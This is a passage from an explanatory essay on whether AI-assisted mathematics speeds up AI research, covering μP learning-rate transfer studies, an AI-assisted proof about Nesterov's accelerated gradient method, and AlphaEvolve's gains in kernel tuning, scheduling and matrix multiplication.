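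*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by ablation. Kalra and Barkeshli started from a standard method that already divides every learning rate by the width. It differs from μP in four other ways, and they tested all 16 combinations of these differences. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from the embedding layer's higher learning rate. Making that one change to the standard method was enough to match μP, and removing it from μP made training unstable. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and they ran each configuration only once.

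Kosson and colleagues questioned μP's assumption that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs better than the random initial weights do, by a factor that grows as √*n*. In their language models, this held only briefly at the start of training, and then the factor fell to about 1 at every width. They argue that from then on, a wide network should change its weights by the same proportion per step as a narrow one, whereas μP prescribes smaller changes for the wide network.

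On their account, the method still works because of weight decay, AdamW's slight shrinking of every weight. Practitioners had found that μP worked best if they strengthened the decay as they lowered the learning rate, keeping the product of the two constant. This eventually makes the proportional changes equal across widths, which cancels μP's rule. μP then matters mainly at the start of training, where it acts like a warm-up, the usual practice of raising the learning rate gradually. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace it with a stronger warm-up. Kalra and Barkeshli disagree about the role of weight decay, because their most stable models transferred well without it and adding it did not fix the unstable ones.

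A curve fitted to experiments may even do better. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, tuned models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the best learning rate, given *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text:

η = 38.4588 × *N*^(−0.2219) × *D*^(−0.3509)

By this formula, doubling the data lowers the best learning rate by about 22 per cent, and doubling the model's size lowers it by about 14 per cent. The researchers then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, models trained with the fitted rate scored clearly better on tests of general knowledge than models trained with settings transferred by an extended version of μP. The researchers also found no benefit from giving different layers different rates, which is hard to reconcile with the two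 ablation studies. However, their models trained for much longer than those in the ablation studies and had a different architecture, in which only some of the weights process each token.

### Depth and training time

μP was a theory of width, but developers also make models deeper and train them for longer. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, studied rules that multiply each contribution by *L*^(−α), where *L* is the number of layers. Earlier theoretical work had argued that settings could not truly transfer across depth for any α, and that 0.5 was the best choice in practice. Another analysis favoured α = 1, which divides each contribution by the number of layers.

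In experiments, the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 layers to 128 with α = 1, but not with α = 0.5. Dey and colleagues called the version with α = 1 CompleteP. At about 1.9 billion parameters, it needed 12 per cent less computation than μP for models with the most efficient shape and 34 per cent less for very deep models with 179 layers. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes continuing disagreement about whether settings transfer across depth, so the question may still be open.

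*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that μP transferred the best peak learning rate across widths, but that longer runs needed a lower rate. It combined μP with a rule that divides the peak rate by the cube root of the increase in training length, so a run eight times as long uses half the rate. A laboratory can then calculate the rate for any width and training length without further tuning.

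Researchers have also had to adapt the rules to new architectures and optimisers. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) extends them to models that combine attention with another way of processing sequences. Qiu and colleagues found that with optimisers that work on whole matrices, such as Muon, μP alone sometimes failed at realistic widths and needed corrections.

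### Theorem, calculation or experiment?

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate under μP settles at a non-zero value as width increases. It came more than three years after *Tensor Programs V*. The proof covers networks that can only compute linear functions of their inputs and are trained by plain gradient descent. Hayou also showed that the best rate for these networks shrinks towards zero under the standard rules.

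Even a proof for real language models would not show that μP saves money, because the best settings must also converge quickly, as Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) point out in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*. Suppose that the gap between a network's error and its infinite-width value shrinks as *n*^(−α), where *n* is the width, and that the same gap for its best settings shrinks as *n*^(−β). Tuning a small model then beats tuning the large one directly only if β is greater than α/2. In one artificial problem, the best learning rate under μP changed abruptly at a width of 8,192, so tuning smaller networks would have given the wrong learning rate for larger ones.

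Yang and colleagues themselves described the method's success as a theoretical puzzle. The small model must be wide enough to have the same best settings as the large one, but not so wide that it performs equally well, or there would be no reason to train the large one. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that most of the early improvement comes from a few directions of change that are much the same at every width, and that these determine the best learning rate. Wider networks would then gain their advantage from the many remaining directions. Measurements on language models support this conjecture but don't prove it.

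The scaling calculation therefore contributed more than any theorem about transfer. Researchers used it to identify which quantities to hold steady and which few rules to try out of a very large number. Experiments then showed that the rules worked at ordinary widths, although several of the assumptions fail there. According to Kalra and Barkeshli, the theory also assumes a fixed amount of data and few training steps relative to the width, and real training violates both assumptions.

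This counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' reply, because a calculation on paper replaced many expensive experiments. It also made cheap experiments more informative, which matters more to a laboratory short of computing power than a faster way of writing proofs. But a machine that only proved theorems would have contributed little, because the calculation for one hidden layer takes only a few lines once someone has decided that every layer's updates should have the same effect at every width. An AI that could make such decisions for each new architecture, derive the rules and test them on small models would be much more useful.

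### Could mathematical AI produce a theory of deep learning?

Carina Hong of Axiom and others hope that strong mathematical AI systems will help explain how neural networks learn. The most ambitious hope is for a complete theory that would let researchers calculate a good design instead of finding one by trial and error.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that this theory is emerging and count μP among its successes. They want it to start from the equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. It should also describe the training process, internal representations and final weights together, and specify where it fails. They concede that people still discover training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

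To replace most of that trial and error, a theory would have to predict at least four things:

- **The best settings.** This is where theory has got furthest. Besides μP, there are rules for batch size. If a researcher doubles the batch, the learning rate should double under plain gradient descent but rise only by a factor of about 1.4 under optimisers such as Adam.
- **How quickly error falls with more data or a larger model.** Laboratories measure this by training a series of models and fitting scaling laws. Simon and colleagues report that no existing framework can reliably predict the exponents in advance for realistic models and data.
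- **Which optimiser will work best.** They describe it as fundamentally unclear why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent on language models.
- **What a model will learn from a given body of text.** This requires a mathematical description of the structure in natural data, and nobody has a good one.

Theorists can solve much simpler systems exactly. In networks without non-linear operations, for instance, they can calculate the order in which training picks up patterns, starting with the strongest. They can also solve a model that treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights. This model predicts test error accurately, but its internal representations stay fixed, so it leaves out much of what makes deep learning effective.

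For more realistic networks, theory has often followed measurement. In the earlier example of a single weight with error *w*²/2, training diverges if the learning rate is above 2. More generally, the limit is 2 divided by the curvature of the error, which measures how sharply the error bends. Experiments showed that when gradient descent uses all the data at every step, the curvature rises until it reaches about 2/η, which puts the learning rate η at the limit, and then hovers there. Theorists later worked out why training doesn't diverge at this point. The weights start to oscillate, and the oscillations push the network towards regions with lower curvature. A prover could have helped work out this explanation, but someone first had to notice the pattern.

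The sceptical case is therefore more about deciding what to prove than about how difficult the proofs are. Several of the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues list first need a definition, such as what counts as a "feature" inside a network or in what sense two networks have learned similar representations. They advise newcomers to run experiments often and to value a simple, useful idea above a difficult theorem.

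On the other hand, deep learning is an unusually good subject for AI to study. Researchers know the equations of training exactly and can record every weight, and many informative experiments are small. Simon and colleagues nevertheless thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expected human experts to remain involved. They wrote in April 2026, before OpenAI's models disproved the Erdős conjecture and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so their doubts are now less convincing for questions that someone has already stated precisely.

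Predicting the exponents of scaling laws would be a good test of this hope because success can be clearly measured, even though there is no theorem to prove. An AI could propose a formula that uses measurable properties of a dataset to predict how fast error should fall, and researchers could check its predictions against small training runs on data the AI had not seen. A formula that worked on many datasets could replace some of the runs laboratories now use to compare data and architectures. They would still need a few large runs to check whether it held at the sizes they care about.

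## Nesterov's method and an AI-assisted proof about it

In October 2025, a mathematician working with ChatGPT settled a 42-year-old question about Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. Yurii Nesterov published the method in 1983, and developers of large language models still use a form of its momentum step. The method is therefore one of the first places to check whether proofs found with AI will change how people train neural networks.

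### How the method works

The method searches for the lowest value of a function *f*, such as a model's error. The theory makes two assumptions about *f*. One is that *f* is convex, so a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The other is that the gradient, ∇*f*, changes by at most *L* times the distance between two points:

|∇*f*(*x*) − ∇*f*(*y*)| ≤ *L*|*x* − *y*|

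*L* therefore limits how sharply the function curves. For the earlier single-weight error, *w*²/2, *L* is 1.

Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, give a general form of the method. With one of the usual choices of settings, it becomes

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *y*ₖ − (1/*L*)∇*f*(*y*ₖ)

*y*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ₊₁ + (*k*/(*k* + 3))(*x*ₖ₊₁ − *x*ₖ)

The first line is an ordinary gradient descent step. The second adds momentum by repeating part of the latest move. The fraction repeated starts at zero and reaches nine-tenths when *k* is 27. The guaranteed upper limit on the gap between *f* and its lowest value shrinks in proportion to 1/*k* with plain gradient descent and 1/*k*² with Nesterov's method. Making that limit 100 times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many steps with gradient descent but only 10 times as many with Nesterov's method.

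These guarantees concern the value of *f*, not the points the method visits, called iterates. If *f* has a single lowest point, the iterates must approach it as the value falls to its minimum. But a convex function can have infinitely many lowest points. For example, *f*(*u*, *v*) = *u*²/2 doesn't depend on *v*, so its lowest points are all the points where *u* = 0. If step *k* landed on *u* = 1/*k* and *v* = sin(log *k*), the value would fall to zero while *v* drifted between −1 and 1 forever, ever more slowly. Nesterov's method doesn't do this on such a simple function, but nobody could prove that its momentum never causes similar drifting on others. Mathematicians had already ruled out such drifting for plain gradient descent.

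### Twelve hours with ChatGPT

Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, had spent more than 40 hours on the problem without AI and made no progress, according to The Decoder. With GPT-5 Pro he solved it in about 12 hours. OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026) reports that he worked from 8 p.m. to midnight on three consecutive evenings and that he had picked the problem partly because it might have a short proof.

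About 80 per cent of the model's arguments were wrong. Ryu looked for the mistakes, kept the correct steps in a growing prompt, and decided when to abandon an approach. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) puts the number of approaches at nearly a dozen. Ryu also found that the model checked its work better in a new chat than in the one that had produced it. The breakthrough came when the model suggested a new way to restructure the equations. The suggestion was wrong as written, but Ryu saw something useful in its structure and developed it.

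Ryu estimated that ChatGPT made his exploration 3 to 10 times as fast. It may have helped more by keeping him going, since he said he would otherwise have given up after three days. Accounts differ on who finished the proof. Jang and Ryu credit ChatGPT with the final argument, whereas OpenAI reports that the model supplied several key steps but could not assemble them into a complete proof.

### The idea of the proof

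The proof first replaces the separate steps with continuous motion. The position *X* at time *t* behaves like a ball rolling downhill against friction that weakens over time:

*X*″ + (3/*t*)*X*′ + ∇*f*(*X*) = 0

Earlier researchers had shown that the ball settles on one point if the 3 is replaced by any larger number, but their techniques did not work for 3, the value that corresponds to Nesterov's method.

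Let *f*\* be the lowest value of *f*, and let *z* be any point where *f* reaches it. The ball's "energy" relative to *z* is

*E*(*z*) = *t*²(*f*(*X*) − *f*\*) + ½|*tX*′ + 2(*X* − *z*)|²

Earlier work had shown that this energy never rises. It can't be negative either, so it approaches a limit. Now suppose that the ball keeps returning close to two different lowest points, *a* and *b*. Subtracting one energy from the other cancels every term that doesn't involve *a* or *b*, and leaves

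*E*(*a*) − *E*(*b*) = *th*′ + 2*h*, where *h* = |*X* − *a*|² − |*X* − *b*|²

Both energies approach limits, so the right-hand side approaches some constant *c*. Multiplying both sides by *t* gives the derivative of *t*²*h*, so *t*²*h* grows like *ct*²/2 and *h* approaches *c*/2. But *h* is close to −|*a* − *b*|² whenever the ball is near *a*, and close to +|*a* − *b*|² whenever it is near *b*. Since the ball keeps returning to both points, *h* can have a limit only if these two values are equal, so *a* and *b* must be the same point.

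Ryu and several other specialists had missed the subtraction in earlier attempts. With it, the rest went quickly. Ryu announced the continuous result on 21 October, and ChatGPT adapted the proof to the actual step-by-step method, a task that Jang and Ryu think would have taken them a day or two. By 24 October three other mathematicians, working from the first announcement, had sent them another proof of the step-by-step case. Starting with continuous motion was also important, because GPT-5 and later versions failed when asked to prove the step-by-step result directly.

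### Mistakes that got past the experts

An early version of the paper also claimed partial results for weaker friction, with a number between 1 and 3 in place of the 3. Jang and Ryu withdrew them after finding an error in an argument the model had generated. They had checked it less carefully because it wasn't the main result.

They also report that GPT-5 Pro could prove the continuous result from a single prompt, succeeding on the third attempt. The prompt suggested comparing pairs of possible end points, which they call a mild hint, although the comparison is central to the proof. The transcript they published as a correct proof assumes without proof that a certain quantity is bounded below, and infers that the integral of *t*|*X*′|² is finite. *Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer* (Ryu, 2026) later gave a convex function for which this integral is infinite.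 The original paper's main proof doesn't use the integral, so it still stands. As with Adam's proof, Lean would have rejected the transcript's argument.

On Ryu's function, the ball circles the lowest point endlessly as it approaches, so it travels an infinite distance. The example also shows why the older techniques failed, since they depended on proving that integrals like the one for this distance are finite. An internal OpenAI model produced all the proofs, and Ryu's part was to understand them and make them clearer. Six months earlier, he had been discarding four-fifths of what ChatGPT produced.

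### A step-size bound improved in 17 minutes

In August 2025, two months before Ryu's result, Sébastien Bubeck publicised a smaller one. It built on *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani, 2025), which studies when the curve of gradient descent's error against the number of steps is convex, meaning that each step reduces the error by no more than the step before. If the curve isn't convex, the error can level off and later drop sharply, so someone watching it might stop too early.

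The plot can fail to be convex even at learning rates below 2/*L*, the limit for convergence. The first version of the paper proved that the plot is convex for rates up to 1/*L* and gave a counterexample for rates above 1.75/*L*. With *L* = 1, the counterexample is *w*²/2 up to *w* = 1 and the straight line *w* − ½ beyond it. If gradient descent starts at *w* = −1.8 with a learning rate of 1.9, the error falls from 1.62 to 1.12 and then to 0.04, so the second step reduces it by more than twice as much as the first.

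Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the bound. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model reasoned for about 17.5 minutes and produced a correct proof for rates up to 1.5/*L*. Bubeck thought most experts would have needed a few days. The human authors had already reached 1.75/*L*, the best possible bound, in a second version that the model had not seen. Their proof adds three inequalities with carefully chosen weights, whereas the model's is closer to a tidier form of the original proof. By November 2025, OpenAI's internal models could derive 1.75/*L* without seeing the paper.

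### No change to training

No developer is known to have changed a training recipe because of either result. Both assume a convex function and exact gradients, and neural network training has neither. Also, in the form of Muon that *Improved Convergence Rates of Muon Optimizer for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) describes as the most common, the share of momentum stays fixed instead of rising towards 1 as it does in Nesterov's method.

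Even without these differences, developers could have done little with the theorem. They already use the method, and the theorem gives them more reason to trust it. They can use the step-size bound to find learning rates that give a well-behaved plot, but not to find the ones that train a model fastest. The opposite answer to Nesterov's question might not have mattered much either, since people kept using Adam after learning that it could fail to converge.

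Developers choose their optimisers by experiment. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained most parts of its V4 models with Muon and Nesterov momentum because this gave faster convergence and more stable training, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For a later model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it kept the momentum but applied Muon separately to each attention head, one of several parallel parts of the attention component. It also replaced Adam in the embedding layer and a few other places with an update that needs less memory. DeepSeek had theoretical and practical reasons for trying these changes, and reports that both worked better in its tests.

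### Looking for a proof that people used

AI has proved many more results about optimisation in 2026, so one of them might have reached practice. Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, list several, including one that closed a gap open since 1996 in convex optimisation without gradients. They also built a system, AutoOPT, that automates much of this kind of research:

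- Conventional software calculates the best step sizes for a given number of steps.
- A language model guesses the general formula behind the numbers and proposes a proof.
- Lean checks the proof.
- People interpret the result and write it up.

AutoOPT, which ran mostly on a laptop and a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription, found a new method for making the gradient small. The method's guarantee is about 1.35 times better than the previous best, but it also holds only for convex functions.

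Some of the new theorems do not give researchers a new method to use. Ye and Liu (2026), in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent*, studied gradient descent without momentum, in which the user fixes all the step sizes in advance. A mixture of short and long steps was already known to shrink the guaranteed gap in proportion to about 1/*k*^1.27. Ye and Liu proved that no schedule of positive steps can achieve a better exponent. They suspected that they could strengthen an earlier proof by bending the path the optimiser takes, and GPT-6 Astra did the detailed calculations needed to construct a suitable function. Researchers can now stop looking for a schedule with a better exponent, but Nesterov's method, with its exponent of 2, was already faster.

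Other proofs explain methods already in use. About two years after the optimiser Muon was released, AI helped with proofs for *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026), a paper on how Muon behaves. People chose the questions and stated the theorems. *On MUON optimization* (2026) notes that the most capable language models with a publicly disclosed optimiser all use Muon, a variant of it or AdamW. People designed Muon and AdamW before AI was proving research-level theorems.

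The nearest thing to a counterexample came from human mathematicians. Muon's original version used the same coefficients in every round of matrix multiplication. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) describes how Robert Gower, David Persson and Noah Amsel worked out the best coefficients for each round. The leading entries in the speed contest for small GPT-2-style models now use their algorithm, Polar Express. Amsel says that Microsoft Research and developers of much larger models use it too. The reported gains combine Polar Express with other improvements, so its own contribution is unclear.

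Polar Express probably spread because its mathematics describes a calculation inside the optimiser, so it doesn't require the network's error to be convex. Part of Gower's contribution was to ask for the best polynomial when everyone else was content with one that worked. Once someone had posed that problem, an AI could plausibly have solved it.

AI has also improved optimisers without proving anything. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an AI agent changed one feature of Muon at a time and tested each change on a language model with 124 million parameters. It found two changes that helped, improving on the original by about 5 per cent. An older optimiser, Lion, came from an automated search through possible update rules. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that optimisers found this way need especially careful testing at larger sizes.

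### Writing theory faster

The stronger evidence of a speed-up comes from theoretical research. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who study the theory of machine learning, used AI agents to write a 50-page paper in three weeks instead of the months it would normally take. In Amazon Science's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, they explain that the paper concerns a network of simple learning systems that share a dataset but have access to different features. They wanted to show that if a long enough chain of these systems together covers all the features, one of them soon comes close to the best possible linear model.

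Kearns and Roth already knew the outline of the proofs. They described each argument informally, and the AI turned it into precise statements and filled in the details. It also proved a small result they hadn't known, which simplified one of the main arguments. They say that in more recent papers, AI has contributed ideas crucial to the results.

The AI's proofs were correct only about three-quarters of the time, and building on an uncorrected error often led nowhere. The AI also kept suggesting going back to a finished part of the project, and it sometimes got stuck for hours on something trivial while writing code for the experiments. An expert can usually fix such problems, but the same tools let less careful people produce polished papers that are wrong or uninteresting.

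If the paper would otherwise have taken three months, the work went about four times as fast. By the earlier formula, speeding up 5 per cent of AI research by that much would speed up the whole by only about 4 per cent. The gain could be larger if researchers took on useful theory they would once have considered too much work, but Kearns and Roth found that models still can't identify which results are interesting or useful. Reviewers have to do that, and they have less time for it because so many AI-written papers are being submitted. Kearns and Roth suggest automated checks, including formal verification, to filter out faulty proofs before a person reads them.

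## AlphaEvolve, an AI search that shortened Gemini's training

The proofs about Nesterov's method did not change how AI models are trained, but another AI system has sped up training. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. It found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices that beat a 56-year-old record, and it also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. The speedup did not come from the matrix result, so AlphaEvolve is not a clear example of mathematics speeding up AI research.

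### How the search works

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs any version of the first and scores it. The starting program can be very crude. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to be the parent, along with a few others as inspiration.
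2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent's code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. If the new program is promising, it goes into the database and can become a parent itself.

The database also keeps some lower-scoring programs that work in unusual ways, because one of them may lead to a better program. The evaluator can start with small tests, so bad programs fail before they use much computing time. The language model often proposes changes that don't work, but these score badly and the system discards them.

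Novikov and colleagues tested the design by removing one part at a time. Results on matrix multiplication got worse when every proposal started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, or when a single small language model wrote all the proposals. The full system used two models, a fast one to produce many proposals and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.

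### From 49 multiplications to 48

The ordinary way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough. If the first matrix has rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) and the second has rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*), the seven products are

*p*₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*)

*p*₂ = (*c* + *d*)*e*

*p*₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*)

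*p*₄ = *d*(*g* − *e*)

*p*₅ = (*a* + *b*)*h*

*p*₆ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*)

*p*₇ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

Adding and subtracting them gives all four entries of the answer.

| Entry | Ordinary method | Strassen's method |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | *ae* + *bg* | *p*₁ + *p*₄ − *p*₅ + *p*₇ |
| Top right | *af* + *bh* | *p*₃ + *p*₅ |
| Bottom left | *ce* + *dg* | *p*₂ + *p*₄ |
| Bottom right | *cf* + *dh* | *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₆ |

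If *a* to *h* are the numbers 1 to 8, the ordinary method gives 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 for the top-right entry. Strassen's method gives *p*₃ = 1 × (6 − 8) = −2 and *p*₅ = 3 × 8 = 24, which also add up to 22.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it seems inefficient for single numbers. But the letters can also stand for matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so the method needs seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49 compared with 64 by the ordinary method. Large blocks take much less work to add than to multiply, so applying the method repeatedly, to blocks within blocks, reduces the work for an *n*-by-*n* matrix from about *n*³ operations to about *n*^2.81.

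AlphaEvolve found a method that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Mathematicians already knew methods with 48 or fewer, but those require *xy* to equal *yx*. This is not generally true for matrices, so those methods don't work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1.

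AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for methods of this kind, rather than the methods themselves. Each method corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional grid of numbers as a sum of simple pieces, with one piece for each multiplication. A program can look for 48 such pieces by starting with random numbers and using gradient descent to bring the sum of the pieces closer to the grid. AlphaEvolve started from a standard version that used Adam. It replaced Adam with AdamW, added random noise to help the search explore, and penalised numbers that were far from a whole or half number. The evaluator rounded the numbers so that the sum could match the grid exactly, and scored each version by the fewest pieces it found and how often it found that few.

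A computer can confirm such a result by adding up the pieces, so this theorem didn't need a long written proof. An optimiser whose convergence theorem is false helped to find it. AlphaEvolve also improved the records for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, soon converted the 4-by-4 method into one that needs only ordinary fractions.

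Saving one multiplication in 49 cuts the total by about 2 per cent. The saving compounds when the method is repeated, so matrices of width 4,096 (4 to the sixth power) need about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method. But each repetition also usually increases rounding errors and requires more additions and data movement, so a chip might take longer despite doing fewer multiplications.

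### A faster kernel for Gemini

Google trains Gemini on its own AI chips, called TPUs. Like other AI chips, a TPU has a small amount of fast memory close to its arithmetic units and a much larger amount of slower memory. A kernel for matrix multiplication therefore divides the matrices into tiles and works on a few tiles at a time.

Suppose the kernel multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices using square tiles of width *t*. To compute one tile of the answer, it loads *n*/*t* tiles from each matrix, or 2*nt* numbers in all. The answer has (*n*/*t*)² tiles, so the total is

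2*nt* × (*n*/*t*)² = 2*n*³/*t*

With *n* = 4,096, the kernel loads about 1.07 billion numbers if the tiles are 128 wide and half as many if they are 256 wide. It does the same 69 billion multiplications either way. But larger tiles aren't always better, because they may not fit in the fast memory or divide the matrix evenly. If a matrix has 4,224 rows, tiles of 128 fit exactly 33 times, while tiles of 256 leave the last one half empty.

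To choose a tile size, engineers usually either time many sizes for each matrix shape, repeating this whenever the shapes change, or write a rule that picks the size from the shape. A good rule is hard to write because it depends on details of the chip, the compiler and the surrounding operations. Novikov and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to improve the rule for one important Gemini kernel. They collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. The evaluator timed each proposed rule on real TPUs with half of the shapes, and the researchers used the other half to check that the winning rule also worked on shapes it hadn't been tuned for.

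The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Google put the rule into production. The search took days, compared with several months of engineers' work according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

These figures imply that the kernel took up only roughly 5 per cent of the training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or about 81 per cent, of its former time, a saving of about 19 per cent. If that saving cut the total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken about 1/19 of the total. Even an instant kernel would therefore have made training only about 1.06 times as fast. A 1 per cent saving is still worth having on a very expensive training run, and Google can use the same rule again.

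### Idle machines and other engineering results

Another of AlphaEvolve's rules helps to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs even if half its processors are idle. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

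−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms favour a job that would use up processors and memory in equal proportion.

For example, a job might need 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 free processors and 16 gigabytes has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 free processors and 64 gigabytes has *m* = 0.125 and scores about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, which keeps the second one's large memory free for a job that needs it.

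The evaluator tested proposed rules in a simulator on records of past workloads. After Google introduced the winning rule, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Engineers could read the rule, which was partly why Google preferred it to a neural network trained for the same purpose.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for FlashAttention, a common way of computing attention, by 32 per cent for one model that Google runs on GPUs. Here it rewrote the code itself, which could have introduced errors. The evaluator compared the new version's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. A formal proof, as in the checking route, might have saved the experts this work. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for a future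 TPU, although other design software independently found the same saving.

### What the kernel owes to mathematics

AlphaEvolve sped up the Gemini kernel by changing how the chip divides up the arithmetic, not the arithmetic itself, so the kernel does not use the 48-multiplication method. Engineers could therefore trust the kernel's answers without a new proof, and they timed it to confirm that it was faster. Google would have made the same saving even if AlphaEvolve had never improved on Strassen's 49. This case therefore does not support the results route, even though the theorem and the kernel both concern matrix multiplication.

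AlphaEvolve gives more support to the methods route, since one search procedure produced both results. That procedure also came partly from work on mathematics. In 2023 DeepMind used a simpler predecessor, FunSearch, on an open mathematical problem, and AlphaEvolve extended the idea from single functions to whole programs. But Google was already using an early version of AlphaEvolve for engineering, and by May 2025 the scheduling rule it produced had been in production for more than a year. Mathematics supplied problems that were easy to score, though DeepMind might have developed much the same system on engineering problems alone.

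AlphaEvolve provides little support for the skill route. Novikov and colleagues found that stronger language models gave better results, but they did not test whether extra mathematical training helped. Knowledge of programming and chips seems at least as relevant to choosing tile sizes as mathematical skill is.

AlphaEvolve relied on measurement to judge the rules, but it proposed them, ran the tests and chose the winner itself, which shows that AI can automate such work. It could do so because timing a kernel is quick. An evaluator can also train a small neural network and report its accuracy, and Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would need 100,000 hours, and researchers would still have to find out whether the best one worked at a larger scale.

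People also have to decide what to measure. Running time is an obvious score for a kernel, but many goals are harder to express. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

### Production gains since 2025

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system now regularly helps Google design TPUs, and one of its circuits has gone into the next generation of chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had taken people months. It also cut by 20 per cent the extra data that Spanner, Google's database system, writes to storage. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time.

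Some customers have reported much larger gains in training. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, reported that models that predict the forces between atoms trained about four times as fast. Google chose these examples to promote a product, and the customers' original code probably left more room for improvement than Gemini's did. Still, the examples show that this kind of search can sometimes speed up a whole training process by far more than 1 per cent.

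Other companies have built similar systems. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's, which wrote kernels that ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads and cut development from weeks to hours. One of its gains came from combining a matrix multiplication with the operation that follows it, so that data could stay in fast memory. People might have thought of combining them, but finding the right tile sizes would have taken a lot of trial and error. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project to train DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips, better tiling alone cut a matrix-multiplication kernel's running time by 6.55 per cent. An AI agent in the same project writes kernels and tests them on real chips, but it can't edit the accuracy test.

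The method is now also available outside large companies. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems.

### Larger theorems, no faster training

The mathematical work that followed AlphaEvolve has been further from practical use. For very large matrices, the best possible method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^ω operations. Nobody knows the value of the exponent ω, but Strassen's method implies that it is at most 2.81, and by 1990 others had lowered this limit to 2.3755.

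In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the limit on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The established proof technique turns any solution of a certain optimisation problem into a limit on ω. Dupont and colleagues used machine learning methods to handle a version of the problem with about 7 million adjustable numbers, up from 25,000. This produced about 60 per cent of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve produced the rest by refining their optimiser. In this case machine learning helped mathematics, which is the reverse of what the results route requires.

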